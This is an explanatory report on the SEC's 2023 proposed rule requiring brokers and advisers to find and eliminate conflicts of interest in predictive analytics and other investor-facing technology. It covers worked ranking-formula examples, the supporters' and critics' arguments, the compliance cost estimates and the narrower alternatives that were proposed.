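A firm would have had to eliminate or neutralize a harmful conflict "promptly" after it determined, or reasonably should have determined, that the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of investors'. What counted as prompt would have depended on the circumstances. A firm that could fix the problem by changing a setting would have had to act soon, but it could have taken longer if the fix required substantial new code. If the firm found the problem before deploying the technology, it would have had to fix it before any investor interaction.

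A firm would not always have had to stop using a conflicted technology while it fixed the conflict. The SEC accepted that withdrawing a tool might sometimes expose investors to more risk than the conflict did. In that case, the firm would generally have been expected to consider monitoring the tool closely, and would have had to check whether its fiduciary duty or Reg BI allowed it to keep using the tool in the meantime.

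The words "reasonably should have determined" meant that a firm could not have avoided the duty by failing to look for conflicts. Suppose a broker never tested its notification system, and SEC examiners later found that it pushed customers toward options because options earned the broker more. If a reasonable test in January would have revealed this, the broker would have had to act promptly after January, even if it learned of the problem only from the examiners. But a firm that took reasonable care and still missed an obscure conflict would not have had to fix it until the conflict came to light.

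The exception for conflicts that existed solely because a firm wanted to open a new account would have applied only to this final step. A firm would still have had to evaluate and test a tool it used to attract customers. The SEC asked whether to deny the exception to firms that used marketing to steer certain people toward especially profitable account types, such as margin accounts.

### Written policies and records

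Any firm that used a covered technology in investor interactions would also have needed written policies and procedures, even if it had never found a conflict. These would have described how the firm evaluated its technologies, how it determined whether a conflict put its interest ahead of investors' interests, and how it decided what to do about such a conflict. Before first using or materially modifying a technology, the firm would have had to describe the technology's material features and any associated conflicts. At least once a year, it would have had to review whether its policies were adequate and whether it was carrying them out effectively, and document the review.

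The SEC would have allowed the level of detail in the required policies to vary. A brief description might have been enough for a model that checks whether a portfolio is diversified enough, because such a model is unlikely to favor the firm. A firm that relied on machine learning with little human supervision would have needed much more, possibly including rules about training data and regular reviews of the system's logs. Failing to adopt the required policies would have been a violation even if no investor was harmed. The law firm Dechert concluded that the rules would require "extensive governance and testing regimes."

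Firms would have had to keep six kinds of record:

- **Evaluations and tests.** A list of the covered technologies used in investor interactions, with the dates when the firm first used and materially modified each one, and a comparison of its intended and actual use and outcomes. For each test, the firm would record the completion date, the methods, any conflicts found, and any resulting changes or restrictions.
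- **Determinations.** Each decision about whether a conflict put the firm's interest first, with the reasons for it.
- **Fixes.** How the firm eliminated or neutralized each harmful conflict.
- **Policies and procedures.** The written policies, including the required descriptions and the date of the last review.
- **Disclosures.** What the firm told investors about its use of covered technologies, and when.
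- **Interventions.** Each time someone altered, overrode or disabled a covered technology, with the date and the reason, and each time an investor asked the firm to alter or restrict one.

Brokers would have had to keep these records for six years and advisers for five. The SEC wanted them mainly so that its examiners could check compliance. Examiners might have learned from the log of interventions, for example, that a technology needed constant correction and was therefore riskier than others. A firm could have reduced the work by listing all its simple spreadsheet models as a single entry. The requirement to record disclosures would not have created any new duty to disclose, and many firms could have met it with a list of references to documents they already had.

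### An illustrative example: ranking two funds

The following example is hypothetical, but it shows how the choice of fix could have affected investors. A robo-adviser ranks funds with this formula:

score = *a* × (investor's net return) + *b* × (firm's revenue)

Both quantities are annual percentages of the amount invested. The firm sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 0.6. Its own fund, the house fund, is expected to return 5.0 percent to the investor after costs and bring the firm 0.5 percent in revenue. An outside fund is expected to return 5.2 percent to the investor after costs and bring the firm no revenue. The two funds are otherwise equally suitable.

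The house fund scores 5.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 5.3, and the outside fund scores 5.2, so the robo-adviser picks the house fund. On an investment of $100,000, the client loses $200 a year and the firm gains $500. If the firm runs the ranking again without the revenue term, the outside fund ranks first, 5.2 to 5.0. The firm's interest changed the choice and made the client worse off, so the firm would have had to act.

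The simplest fix is to set *b* to 0, which eliminates the conflict. The formula then depends only on the investor's return, so the better fund ranks higher however small its advantage.

The firm could also eliminate the conflict by changing its business. If its 0.5 percent came from fees charged to the house fund, and it gave that money back to investors, the fund would return 5.5 percent and earn the firm nothing. The fund would then rank first based on investors' returns alone.

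A counterweight is less reliable. Suppose the firm keeps *b* at 0.6 but increases *a*, the weight on the investor's return. The revenue term still adds 0.3 points to the house fund's score. The outside fund's return is 0.2 points higher, which gives it an advantage of 0.2 × *a* on the return term. The outside fund therefore scores higher overall only if 0.2 × *a* is more than 0.3, which requires *a* to be more than 1.5.

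That value is not enough if the funds' returns are closer together. If the outside fund returns 5.05 percent, its advantage is only 0.05 points, and *a* must be more than 6. With an advantage of 0.01 points, *a* must be more than 30. In general, *a* must be greater than 0.3 divided by the difference in returns. As that difference shrinks toward zero, *a* must grow without limit, so no fixed value works for every pair of funds.

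A large counterweight limits the harm. With *a* at 6, the robo-adviser can pick the house fund only when it returns at most 0.05 percentage points less than the alternative, which costs the client no more than $50 a year on $100,000. With *a* at 30, the client can lose at most $10 a year. The firm would still earn $500 a year from each of those choices, and the client would still have the worse fund, though a firm might argue that the loss is smaller than the error in any forecast of returns. Since the SEC set no numerical weights, firms and examiners could have disagreed about whether a choice that cost the client so little still put the firm's interest first.

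Another approach is to rank funds by the investor's expected return alone and use revenue only to break ties. The investor then never gets a fund with a lower expected return, however small the difference. This works only if tied returns are exactly equal. If the firm first rounded returns to the nearest half point, 5.2 and 5.0 would both become 5.0, and revenue would again decide the ranking.

The SEC might not have accepted even an honest tie-break, which uses the firm's revenue only to choose among equally good funds. The agency said that a conflict may need no action if the outcome is equally favorable to the investor with or without the firm's interest, which suggests that a tie-break would be acceptable. But it also considered a broker that uses an algorithm to choose general investment ideas for its customers. The broker would have had to act if the algorithm tended to give investments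 that earned the broker more greater prominence than other options "of equal or better quality," as a revenue tie-break would.

Finally, the firm might remove revenue from the formula but add a bonus of 0.3 points for funds under its own brand. The house fund would again score 5.3 and beat the outside fund. The SEC stated in a footnote that replacing a factor that favors the firm with a proxy for it neither eliminates nor neutralizes a conflict. Someone who searched the code only for revenue data would miss the problem, but comparing the rankings with and without the brand bonus would reveal it.

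The table shows the scores under each approach. The house fund returns 5.0 percent in every row.

| Approach | House fund's score | Score of outside fund returning 5.2% | Score of outside fund returning 5.05% | Does the better fund win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.6) | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.05 | No |
| Revenue removed (*b* = 0) | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.05 | Yes |
| Counterweight of *a* = 2 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 10.1 | Only the fund returning 5.2% |
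| Counterweight of *a* = 7 | 35.3 | 36.4 | 35.35 | Yes, but not if the gap is below about 0.043 points |
| Revenue used only to break ties | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.05 | Yes |
| Revenue replaced by a brand bonus of 0.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.05 | No |

Whether the firm would need to change the formula also depends on which funds are available. If the only alternative returned 4.9 percent, the original formula would pick the house fund with or without the revenue term, and the firm could reasonably leave it unchanged. If the robo-adviser later added the fund returning 5.2 percent to its menu, the unchanged formula would start to cost clients money. A firm that tested the formula only before launch would miss this.

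## The case for regulating the objective

The SEC voted 3 to 2 to issue the proposal on July 26, 2023, with Commissioners Caroline Crenshaw and Jaime Lizárraga joining Chair Gensler. Gensler gave his reasons that day in the *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. He said that a conflict of interest can arise if a firm's "optimization function" includes the firm's interest as well as the investor's, and that software can repeat that conflict in the firm's dealings with all its investors.

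Gensler used his own taste in colors as an example. His mother used to dress his identical twin in red and him in green, and he thought he might now react less favorably to green prompts. An investing app could learn this and show him another color. He asked whether a firm would do so to improve his investment decisions or to increase its own revenue. The screen would look the same either way. A red button contains no false statement or securities recommendation, so a regulator who examined only the message would find nothing wrong. To identify the conflict, the regulator would need to know what objective the system used to select the color.

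According to Gensler, a conflict exists when a firm's function optimizes for the firm's interests "and not solely for yours." This matches the proposal's broad definition of a conflict, but the proposal's duty to act is narrower. In a speech to the National Press Club nine days before the vote, Gensler previewed the kinds of conflict the rule would cover. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Proposes New Rules Targeting Use of Predictive Data Analytics* notes that he also warned in the speech that firms' use of technology could "heighten financial fragility," a separate concern from conflicts of interest.

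In *Expanding Investor Protection*, Lizárraga (2023) mainly asked whether the existing rules still protected retail investors well enough as technology changed. He concluded that they did not, citing public feedback and the SEC's own examinations and enforcement work. His central factual claim was that firms can design technology to influence investors for the firms' benefit, but he did not say how many firms did so.

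### One conflict, many investors

In the proposing release, the SEC first argued that biased advice could spread at scale. A firm might use one algorithm to generate advice and deliver it through a chatbot, push notifications and a robo-adviser. If the algorithm drifted toward investments that earned the firm more, or if its data were biased toward them from the start, the advice could reach many investors through all three channels before anyone noticed the bias.

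If a salesperson steers 200 clients into a fund that costs each of them an extra $20 a year, the clients lose $4,000 a year in total. Software that does the same to a million clients costs them $20 million a year, but each client still loses only $20, which few would notice or complain about.

Better Markets (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, added that a commission sways some salespeople and not others, whereas a biased algorithm affects every client. That is true of a robo-adviser that ranks funds for all its clients by one formula, but less true of a system that tailors its prompts, which might do most of its harm to the customers who respond to them most readily.

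The claim about scale is empirical and hard to dispute, but it does not show that disclosure is inadequate. A firm can send a disclosure to a million customers as easily as it can send them biased advice. Scale mainly strengthens the case for finding conflicts early.

### Why the SEC thought disclosure would fail

The SEC wrote that disclosure "may be ineffective" for these technologies because of how often the software interacts with investors, the size of its datasets, the complexity of its algorithms, and its ability to learn what each investor prefers. An accurate disclosure might therefore have to be long, highly technical and variable, and investors would have difficulty understanding it.

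A broker whose notification system maximizes trades could tell customers once that its software "may consider factors that benefit us." That statement would remain true however the model changed, but it would not help a customer decide what to do about today's alert. The broker could instead explain with each alert how its interest had affected the choice. A customer who received an alert every trading day would then get about 250 explanations a year, each different from those sent to other customers.

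The Consumer Federation of America (2023) wrote that conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics are too complex and change too quickly for most investors to understand them and protect themselves. Better Markets argued that firms market automated advice mainly to younger and less financially sophisticated people, who are less able to judge a conflict. It added that young people are also less likely to read about one. It also thought investors might discount a robo-adviser's disclosures because they believed they were getting good professional advice at low cost.

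NASAA (2023), the association of state and provincial securities regulators in North America, argued that when a conflict is built into an allocation model, even an investor who understands the disclosure may be unable to tell when the conflict is affecting the advice, or to do anything about it. It also pointed out that a financial professional can explain a company's disclosures to an investor, but when the disclosure is about the professional's own firm, the investor has only the conflicted firm to explain it.

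An investor who learns of a conflict can still choose another firm, so NASAA's argument is strongest where competitors have similar conflicts or where moving an account is costly. Opponents objected to the SEC's whole approach to disclosure. Commissioner Peirce's dissent, *Through the Looking Glass* (2023), called this approach a "loss of faith" in a pillar of securities regulation. Researchers have used experiments to study how well investors understand and use disclosures.

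### Prompts and psychology

Disclosure gives people information to reason with, but many digital prompts do not depend on reasoning. The SEC was concerned about design features that lead investors to act sooner and with less information. It described software that sends a customer more notifications about a product because she paused on it while scrolling, and apps that influence trading decisions through their layout and presentation of data.

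Pace University's investor rights clinic had made a similar argument in its 2021 letter. It said live price alerts prompt people to check their portfolios, which can lead them to make trades they would not otherwise have made, and that such features may influence investors without their realizing it. If the clinic was right, a notice that the broker profits from trading may not help customers who never deliberately decided to trade.

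Better Markets (2024) compared investing apps with dating and sports-betting apps, which critics accuse of using similar techniques to keep people hooked. Its evidence was a lawsuit against a dating company and an addiction therapist's warnings about betting. These make the concern plausible, but neither measures how brokers' prompts affect investors.

The psychological argument is also an empirical claim, and it applies more strongly to some tools than to others. The SEC would have applied the same rule to a broker's alerts and an adviser's ranked list of funds. But a customer may be unable to ignore a well-timed alert even after learning why the broker sent it, while a client who reads the list over a weekend has more opportunity to use a disclosure.

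### Testing software and testing people

Another reason the SEC gave for requiring firms to eliminate or neutralize conflicts was that many of the technologies can be tested in ways that people cannot. A firm can use an A/B test to see whether changing only the commission changes the software's advice, and then adjust the weights, but it cannot repeat a salesperson's meeting with the same client to make that comparison.

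The SEC's example of a chatbot that learns biased selling from past conversations shows why testing might be needed. A firm that checked only for financial incentives would find none in the chatbot, and abolishing staff commissions would not change what it had already learned. The firm could, however, compare the chatbot's answers with those of a version trained without the suspect conversations, a test it could not run on an experienced salesperson because it has no equivalent way to remove a habit.

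NASAA thought testing could also protect honest staff. An adviser acting in good faith may pass on conflicted advice from a tool the firm supplied, because the adviser can see the bias no better than the client can.

This argument is in some tension with the one about disclosure, because the SEC described the technologies as too complex to explain to investors but expected firms to find the conflicts in them. The two positions are compatible if testing can show what a system does without showing why. A firm can measure whether its revenue changes a ranking even if nobody can explain every step of the calculation. But the firm has to know which interest to test for, and this is hardest with the opaque models that worried the SEC most.

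### Evidence of harm

Supporters said the danger was more than theoretical, and their best-known example was the 2022 Charles Schwab case over cash held in robo-adviser portfolios. The SEC alleged that Schwab had advertised the portfolios as having no advisory fee but had not disclosed its conflict of interest over the cash, or that holding so much cash could reduce clients' returns in a rising market. Schwab agreed to pay a $135 million penalty, according to Better Markets.

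The case shows that a firm's interest can determine what an automated service does with clients' money. It is weaker evidence for the new rule. The SEC acknowledged that the case focused on a failure to disclose, and the portfolios held preset amounts of cash, so no model had learned to favor the firm. The SEC also said that the proposal would have required firms to look for this type of conflict, even though the proposal's definition had a gap for affiliates.

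A second case, closer to the concern about prompts, involved Robinhood. In January 2024 it agreed to pay $7.5 million and change its practices to resolve allegations by Massachusetts regulators that it had encouraged inexperienced investors to make risky trades. Better Markets also cited a 2017 lawsuit alleging that Morningstar and Prudential had designed a robo-adviser to steer people toward investments with high fees. All three examples rest on allegations, two of which were settled, and three cases are too few to show how common the problem was. The SEC wrote only that firms' early use of AI "may already be exposing investors" to such risks.

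### Who should bear the risk

The conclusion that firms should remove harmful conflicts depends not only on these factual claims but also on a judgment about who should bear the risk. The firm chooses the software, profits from it and is better placed than the customer to test it, so supporters thought the firm should pay to look for conflicts and bear the consequences of missing them.

Better Markets applied this principle strictly, arguing that a firm should not be allowed to use a system with clients if the system was too complex for the firm to identify its conflicts. That would protect investors from hidden bias, but it would also deprive them of opaque tools that served them well. Better Markets accepted that the rule would lead some firms to give up some technologies and did not consider this a flaw. In its view, firms could not justify conflicted advice by saying that unconflicted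 advice cost too much.

Critics had complained about the cost of testing tens of thousands of technologies. Better Markets replied that the critics themselves had conceded that the vast majority raised no issues. This does not fully answer the complaint, because a firm would have had to evaluate each tool to establish that it was harmless. Better Markets argued more convincingly that the benefits of investor protection are often hard to express in dollars, and that agencies must sometimes act without a complete estimate. Deciding how much cost to impose for a benefit of unknown size requires a value judgment.

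Acting before widespread harm had occurred was also a value judgment. NASAA considered scale an important reason to address conflicts before they affected many investors. It thought the usual sequence of guidance, examinations, risk alerts and enforcement would take years and leave investors vulnerable in the meantime. A regulator more worried about discouraging useful tools could accept the same facts and prefer to wait.

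### What supporters wanted changed

The SEC had recorded 53 comments when the comment period closed in October 2023, most of them from industry opponents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry*. Supporters included a group of law professors and legal scholars, who backed the rule in the *Comment letter of scholars of securities regulation, financial advice, and technology law* (2023).

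NASAA proposed narrowing the definition of covered technology to a tool that "is designed to or has the potential to generate a conflict of interest" through the way it optimizes, predicts or guides. It reasoned that when an adviser uses a spreadsheet of fees to choose a product, the adviser rather than the spreadsheet creates the conflict. The change might have spared firms from examining simple tools, but a firm would have needed some idea of whether a tool could create a conflict before it knew whether the rule applied.

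The SEC's proposal expressly covered some spreadsheet models, but NASAA and Better Markets, two of its main supporters, both said that it did not cover mundane technologies such as spreadsheets. They were therefore defending a narrower rule than the one the SEC had proposed.

NASAA wanted the rule to be stricter in another respect. It asked the SEC to say explicitly that a broker has a conflict when its technology "causes an investor to trade," and to make brokers look for any increase in trading. Otherwise, it warned, a broker could defend a feature that kept customers on its app by saying that investors should spend more time thinking about their investments. Under NASAA's wording, a broker could not have avoided the definition by denying that the number of trades was a proxy for revenue. A reminder that led someone to buy a retirement fund would also have counted as a conflict, but the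 broker would have had to change it only if the reminder put the broker's interests ahead of the investor's.

NASAA was also drafting a more direct model rule for the states. If a broker used any method to feature or promote a type of account, a specific security or an investment strategy to a retail customer, the resulting transaction would count as a recommendation. The broker's existing best-interest duties would then apply without a separate rule about technology.

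Supporters disagreed about whether disclosure should ever be enough. NASAA thought it could be when a conflict was easy to see, and asked the SEC to specify which conflicts firms could disclose and which they had to mitigate or eliminate. Better Markets opposed a similar exception that the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee considered in 2024, arguing that firms could write disclosures that investors would misunderstand or overlook. Lizárraga also criticized the committee's draft for giving too little weight to the views of retail investors, according to FindKnowDo's *Commissioner Lizárraga Criticizes IAC Draft Recommendations on Digital Engagement Practices*.

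Better Markets considered the proposal only a first step. It wanted firms to review the code behind their advice for anything that could harm investors, including errors and biases that didn't benefit the firm. It also asked the SEC to review financial AI regularly and to study what might happen if millions of people chose investments using the same or similar models.

Better Markets cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as the source of the SEC's legal authority. The act lets the agency restrict "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes" among brokers and advisers. Critics argued that the heading and surrounding provisions narrowed this power. Better Markets replied that a heading cannot limit the plain words of a statute.

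Some requests were about making the rule workable. In 2024, Representatives Sherman and Foster, both Democrats, asked the SEC to clarify the rule so that it would not inadvertently limit access to tools that help people reach their financial goals. NASAA asked for at least a year between adoption and enforcement, because smaller firms in particular would need time to combine legal and technical expertise and some tools for explaining black-box models might not exist yet.

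## The case against the rule and the narrower versions offered

Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against the proposal and published their dissents the same day. The industry's letters followed that fall. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers, investment banks and asset managers, counted nearly 100 written submissions in *Using Technology to Benefit Markets and Investors*, a joint post with the law firm Debevoise. Most came from institutions and industry groups strongly opposed to the rule. *Investor Advisory Committee recommends scaling down SEC's predictive analytics proposal* (Powell, 2024) also lists the US Chamber of Commerce, the Investment Company Institute and the Investment Adviser Association as strong critics. Some opponents wanted the SEC to abandon the rule, and others wanted a narrower one.

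### Spreadsheets, calculators and the abacus

Peirce wrote that the definition of covered technology could include spreadsheets, commonly used software, math formulas and statistical tools. Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals*, added the electronic calculator and suggested that even an abacus might legally qualify. His practical concern was that firms would have had to document why harmless tools posed no conflict, which he thought could take "countless hours." SIFMA's comment letter made the same complaint about "many routine and long-standing practices."

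Uyeda's calculator example overstates the rule's reach. A covered technology had to optimize, predict, guide, forecast or direct something related to investing, and a device that only adds numbers does none of these. By the SEC's reasoning about spreadsheets, the rule would not have covered the calculator, though it would have covered a formula an adviser worked out on it to forecast a client's savings. Uyeda's other example, a program that shows how a client's retirement assets change with the mix of stocks, bonds and cash, clearly met the definition, and large firms have many such programs.

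The SEC wrote the rule broadly so that it would keep protecting investors as technology changed. The agency also expected simple tools to need less work. A firm could have tested a spreadsheet while reviewing its formulas, and later retested only a sample of its tools. These concessions would have reduced the work on each tool but not the number of tools covered. To use them, a firm would first have needed a list of every formula and model its staff used with investors. SIFMA said the duties to keep such an inventory and balance interests would often be impractical, if not impossible, to carry out.

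### Informed consent

Peirce's deepest objection was to the SEC's treatment of disclosure. US securities law has generally let people accept a conflict once they know about it, because it presumes they can judge for themselves. Peirce accused the SEC of treating investors as "powerless pawns" of technology and asked what other rules would have to change if people could not resist a prompt from an investing app. LSTA (2023), the trade group for the corporate loan market, similarly said that the SEC had departed from decades of accepted practice.

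Reg BI allows a broker to limit the mutual funds it sells to those run by its affiliate, as long as it discloses this and its recommendations still meet the rule's other requirements. A draft by a subcommittee of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, quoted by Peirce (2024), in *Change*, contrasted this with the proposal, under which a firm could not resolve a conflict related to its software through disclosure alone. According to the draft, disclosure might be enough for more understandable tools, though no firm could adequately disclose the workings of a deeply opaque algorithm.

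Gensler replied that disclosure alone was already insufficient, as Nelson (2023) reported. Brokers and advisers must act in the investor's best interest and not put their own interests first, even after they disclose a conflict. On this view, the rule would not have banned anything that firms could previously do with an investor's consent.

That answers much of the objection when a broker makes a recommendation or an adviser gives advice. It doesn't help with prompts that are not recommendations, because Reg BI does not apply to them. It also strengthens the criticism that, if existing law already prohibited the conduct, the new rule would mainly have added testing and records. Uyeda called the rule "wholly unnecessary" for that reason. The SEC said the rule would have specified what an adviser must do when a technology is too complex for full and fair disclosure, without changing the underlying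 duty. But the rule would also have covered formulas simple enough for an adviser to explain to a client in a sentence.

### Proving that a model is clean

Peirce asked how a firm could ever be comfortable that it had tested enough to find what the SEC had called "one conflicted factor among thousands."

Each test can rule out a problem only in the factor it examines. Suppose a firm removed a model's 5,000 inputs one at a time to see whether the model's recommendations changed. Even if every test came back clean, two inputs might still favor the firm in combination, such as a fund's brand and a customer's age, and 5,000 inputs make about 12.5 million pairs.

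The SEC asked firms for steps that were sufficient under the circumstances, not for certainty. But it acknowledged that for some kinds of machine learning a firm might have "no practical or financially viable way" to show that no conflict existed, and it expected that investors could then lose access to the tool. The SEC and its critics therefore agreed that some models could not meet the standard, but disagreed about whether firms should be allowed to use them anyway.

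Firms would also have had to guess how examiners would judge their efforts, and Peirce doubted that any firm, large or small, would feel confident in its guess.

### The same conflict in a person

The last question in Peirce's dissent was about the premise that AI is complex enough to need special rules: "Aren't humans even more complex?"

Two advisers might each put a client into an in-house fund when a slightly better one is available. One chooses the in-house fund from memory, knowing that it pays the firm more, while the other uses a spreadsheet that gives points for revenue. Both owe the client the same fiduciary duty, but the rule would have required only the second adviser's firm to test for the conflict, keep records of the test, and eliminate or neutralize the effect. Peirce thought this difference contradicted the SEC's claim that the rule was technology-neutral.

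The SEC used "neutral" to mean that it was not choosing which technologies firms should use. It justified the extra steps on the grounds that the technologies are complex and can rapidly spread a conflict across a firm's customers. That reasoning fits an app that sends a million notifications, but not the second adviser's spreadsheet, which is simple and may be used with only a few dozen clients. A better defense of requiring the extra steps for the spreadsheet is that the firm can test it but cannot test the first adviser's memory.

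Treating advice from software and advice from people differently could also have given firms a way around the rule. The SEC expected that some firms might find an advice chatbot too costly under the rule and use people instead, which it described as a possible loss of efficiency. The switch might also have left the conflict in place, since those people could have had the same incentive to favor the firm, and the rule would not have applied to advice they gave without software.

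### Tools that firms would give up

The SEC acknowledged that compliance costs could lead firms to avoid some technologies "even if the technologies did not create any conflicts of interest." Firms might also update their software less often. Peirce and Uyeda argued that investors would be worse off as a result.

Customers with little money had the most to lose. An adviser who charges 1 percent a year earns $30 on a $3,000 account. At the hourly rate the SEC used in its cost estimates, that pays for about four minutes of staff time, so such accounts are viable mainly when the service is largely automated. Robinhood customers made a similar point in a form letter, which the SEC labeled *Letter Type B*, saying the rule would make it harder and more expensive for them to invest. The SEC's index of submissions, *Comments on Conflicts of Interest*, lists 34 copies or variations of the letter.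 These show that some customers valued the app, but they don't establish how the rule would have changed it.

Small firms would have had fewer customers to spread the cost over. The SEC said the rule "could" create barriers to entry, and Peirce asked why it had not written "would." The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds and other private funds, predicted more consolidation in the industry and called on the SEC to withdraw the proposal, according to Markets Media's *SEC Urged to Withdraw Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*.

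The SEC suggested several offsetting effects. Vendors could compete to offer software that already complied, which would especially help small firms. Slower updates might keep some flawed products off the market. Investors who trusted the technology more might invest more, and firms might compete harder on fees and service. The agency did not estimate how many tools firms would drop or how many investors would gain confidence, so it could not determine which effect was larger.

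### What compliance would have cost

SEC staff estimated the cost of finding and fixing conflicts for two kinds of firm. "Simple" firms used tools such as spreadsheets and basic algorithms, while "complex" firms used machine learning, language software or large datasets. Judging by the firm counts, the staff treated about one firm in ten as complex. They estimated the hours each step would take and multiplied them by $446, a blended hourly rate for six kinds of employee, including programmers, lawyers and portfolio managers.

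| Step | Simple firm, initial | Simple firm, annual | Complex firm, initial | Complex firm, annual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate technologies and identify conflicts | 10 hours, $4,460 | 5 hours, $2,230 | 100 hours, $44,600 | 50 hours, $22,300 |
| Determine which conflicts need action | 5 hours, $2,230 | 2.5 hours, $1,115 | 50 hours, $22,300 | 25 hours, $11,150 |
| Eliminate or neutralize them | 10 hours, $4,460 | 5 hours, $2,230 | 200 hours, $89,200 | 100 hours, $44,600 |
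| Total per firm | 25 hours, $11,150 | 12.5 hours, $5,575 | 350 hours, $156,100 | 175 hours, $78,050 |
| All firms (16,182 simple, 1,798 complex) | $180 million | $90 million | $281 million | $140 million |

A note to the SEC's table gives 17,719 simple firms instead of 16,182, apparently because it counts every registered adviser as simple. Using the higher number would add about $17 million to the initial cost.

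The SEC separately estimated that paperwork would cost each firm $43,417 a year: $14,610 for policies and procedures, $18,955 for written descriptions of its technologies, $2,230 for the annual review and $7,622 for records. That total is nearly four times what a simple firm would have spent at the start on finding and fixing conflicts. Across all 17,980 firms in the table, paperwork at that rate would have cost about $781 million a year.

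Peirce found the SEC's estimates of hours hard to reconcile with the process it described, and asked the staff how they had reached them. The estimates were for a whole firm, however many technologies it used. Opponents said at least one firm had counted tens of thousands of technologies. If a complex firm had 30,000, the 100 hours estimated for the first step would allow 12 seconds for each.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the SEC estimated 100 hours for complex firms in general, not for the largest, and a firm could have handled many simple tools together. But even at ten minutes per tool, the first step would have taken 5,000 hours and cost $2.2 million, 50 times the SEC's estimate. The industry's count also has weaknesses, since it came from one unnamed firm and depended on how that firm read a broad definition.

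Opponents said the rule would cost billions of dollars but showed no calculation. The SEC's own estimates come close to supporting this, with an initial cost of $461 million and a year of paperwork at $781 million, or about $1.2 billion in total if the estimates do not overlap. The SEC described the benefits but did not estimate their dollar value.

### Alternatives the SEC considered

The SEC discussed six alternatives to its proposal, some of which would not have narrowed the rule. Requiring senior staff or technical experts to certify a firm's policies, for instance, would have made it stricter. Expressly allowing firms to rely on outside reviewers might have cut costs for small firms, but the agency feared a "race to the bottom" as reviewers competed for business.

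Uyeda argued that if the SEC was worried about brokers' prompts that were not recommendations, it should have written a rule for that gap alone. The SEC had considered a similar alternative, which would have applied the rule only to those prompts and left recommendations and investment advisers under existing law. It objected that investors would lose the benefit of testing in most of their dealings with firms, and that a broker's notification would be subject to more prescriptive requirements than an outright recommendation to buy a stock. Under a variation of this alternative, every firm would still have needed written policies and records, but the duty to eliminate or neutralize conflicts would have applied only to brokers' non-recommendation prompts.

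Another alternative would have replaced that duty with a standard disclosure form that each firm filed with the SEC. The form would have listed the technologies the firm used, how they worked, what data they drew on, which outside vendors were involved and what conflicts the firm had found. Investors could have compared firms more easily, but the SEC doubted that even a standard form would let investors give informed consent to technology that changed as it learned about them.

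### The Investor Advisory Committee

The Investor Advisory Committee, a statutory panel that advises the SEC, also looked for a middle position. Its members included people from the financial industry, investor advocates, academics and regulators, according to InvestmentNews' *Panel suggests SEC use existing rules to address advisor AI conflicts* (2023). At a December 2023 meeting, they discussed the draft that defended disclosure for simpler tools.

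Nelson reports that the draft criticized the proposal for covering virtually all technologies and for treating immaterial conflicts as conflicts. It favored Reg BI's approach, in which firms disclose conflicts and mitigate or eliminate some. But it called for counting prompts that encourage trading as recommendations, which would have brought more broker conduct under Reg BI. Lizárraga said that the subcommittee had called the rule far-reaching "without much substantive basis." Peirce asked whether guidance would be enough, or whether the SEC should pause the rule while it consulted investors.

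The committee rewrote the draft before voting. Peirce complained that the new version was much milder and had lost the passage about in-house funds. On March 7, 2024, the committee approved it by 17 votes to 4, with one abstention, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on March 7, 2024* (2024). As Powell summarizes it, the committee advised the SEC to:

- narrow covered technology to the particular risks of predictive analytics and AI;
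- narrow investor interaction to technologies that interact directly with investors or aid in that interaction;
- use the current definition of a conflict of interest;
- use the existing framework to mitigate or eliminate conflicts when disclosure is inadequate;
- clarify what counts as a recommendation under Reg BI.

Paul Roye, who presented the recommendation, said the committee, unlike many in the industry, was not asking the SEC to withdraw the proposal. Some members had felt that a uniform move away from disclosure went too far, according to SIFMA's notes on the discussion, *Securities and Exchanges Commission (SEC): Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024).

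Cristina Martin Firvida, the SEC's Investor Advocate, voted against the committee's advice. According to Powell, Martin Firvida argued that if the rule covered only exceptionally complex and opaque technologies, firms should not be able to rely on disclosure alone. The committee's narrower definition was in tension with its reliance on disclosure. Disclosure works best for tools that investors can understand, but the definition would have removed many of those tools from the rule and left mostly the software that is hardest to explain. The committee did allow for stronger measures where disclosure was inadequate, but in practice the firm would usually have been the first to decide when it was.

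Leslie Van Buskirk, Wisconsin's securities regulator, opposed the recommendation because she thought it would weaken the main benefit of the SEC's approach, that firms would address conflicts as early as possible. She also wanted the rule to cover software that staff use internally, according to SIFMA.

### What each narrower version would have dropped

Other critics objected to parts of the rule's scope. SIFMA said the SEC had not explained why advisers' institutional clients needed the same protection as individuals. The investment research firm Morningstar thought the rule tried to address too much at once by combining game-like trading apps, AI and conflicts of interest, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC AI proposal would hurt retirement savers, industry group warns*. The SEC had itself asked whether to limit the rule to retail investors, to advice and recommendations, or to predictive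 analytics and AI.

The table applies these limits to three tools based on the SEC's examples, with some details added. The first is a broker's system that emails a customer about stocks on their watch list, selecting the alerts most likely to lead to a trade. The second is an adviser's spreadsheet that uses past correlations to choose an individual client's asset mix and favors funds that pay the adviser. The third is a hedge fund adviser's model that rejects investments that would earn the adviser too small a performance fee. All the fund's investors are pension plans.

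| Narrower version | Watch-list alerts | Spreadsheet for an individual | Fee screen at a hedge fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail investors only | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Only brokers' prompts that are not recommendations | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Only advice and recommendations | Dropped, unless an alert is a recommendation | Kept | Kept |
| Only predictive analytics and AI | Kept if the system learns from customer data | Probably dropped | Kept if the model uses machine learning to project returns |
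| Standard disclosure form instead of removal | Kept, but the firm need only disclose | Kept, but the firm need only disclose | Kept, but the firm need only disclose |

Limiting the rule to advice and recommendations would have excluded the alerts, the only one of the three tools that no best-interest duty clearly covers. Uyeda's version would have kept the alerts and excluded the other two tools. Clients of advisers using those two tools would have lost the required testing and the duty to neutralize conflicts, but the advisers would still have owed them a fiduciary duty.

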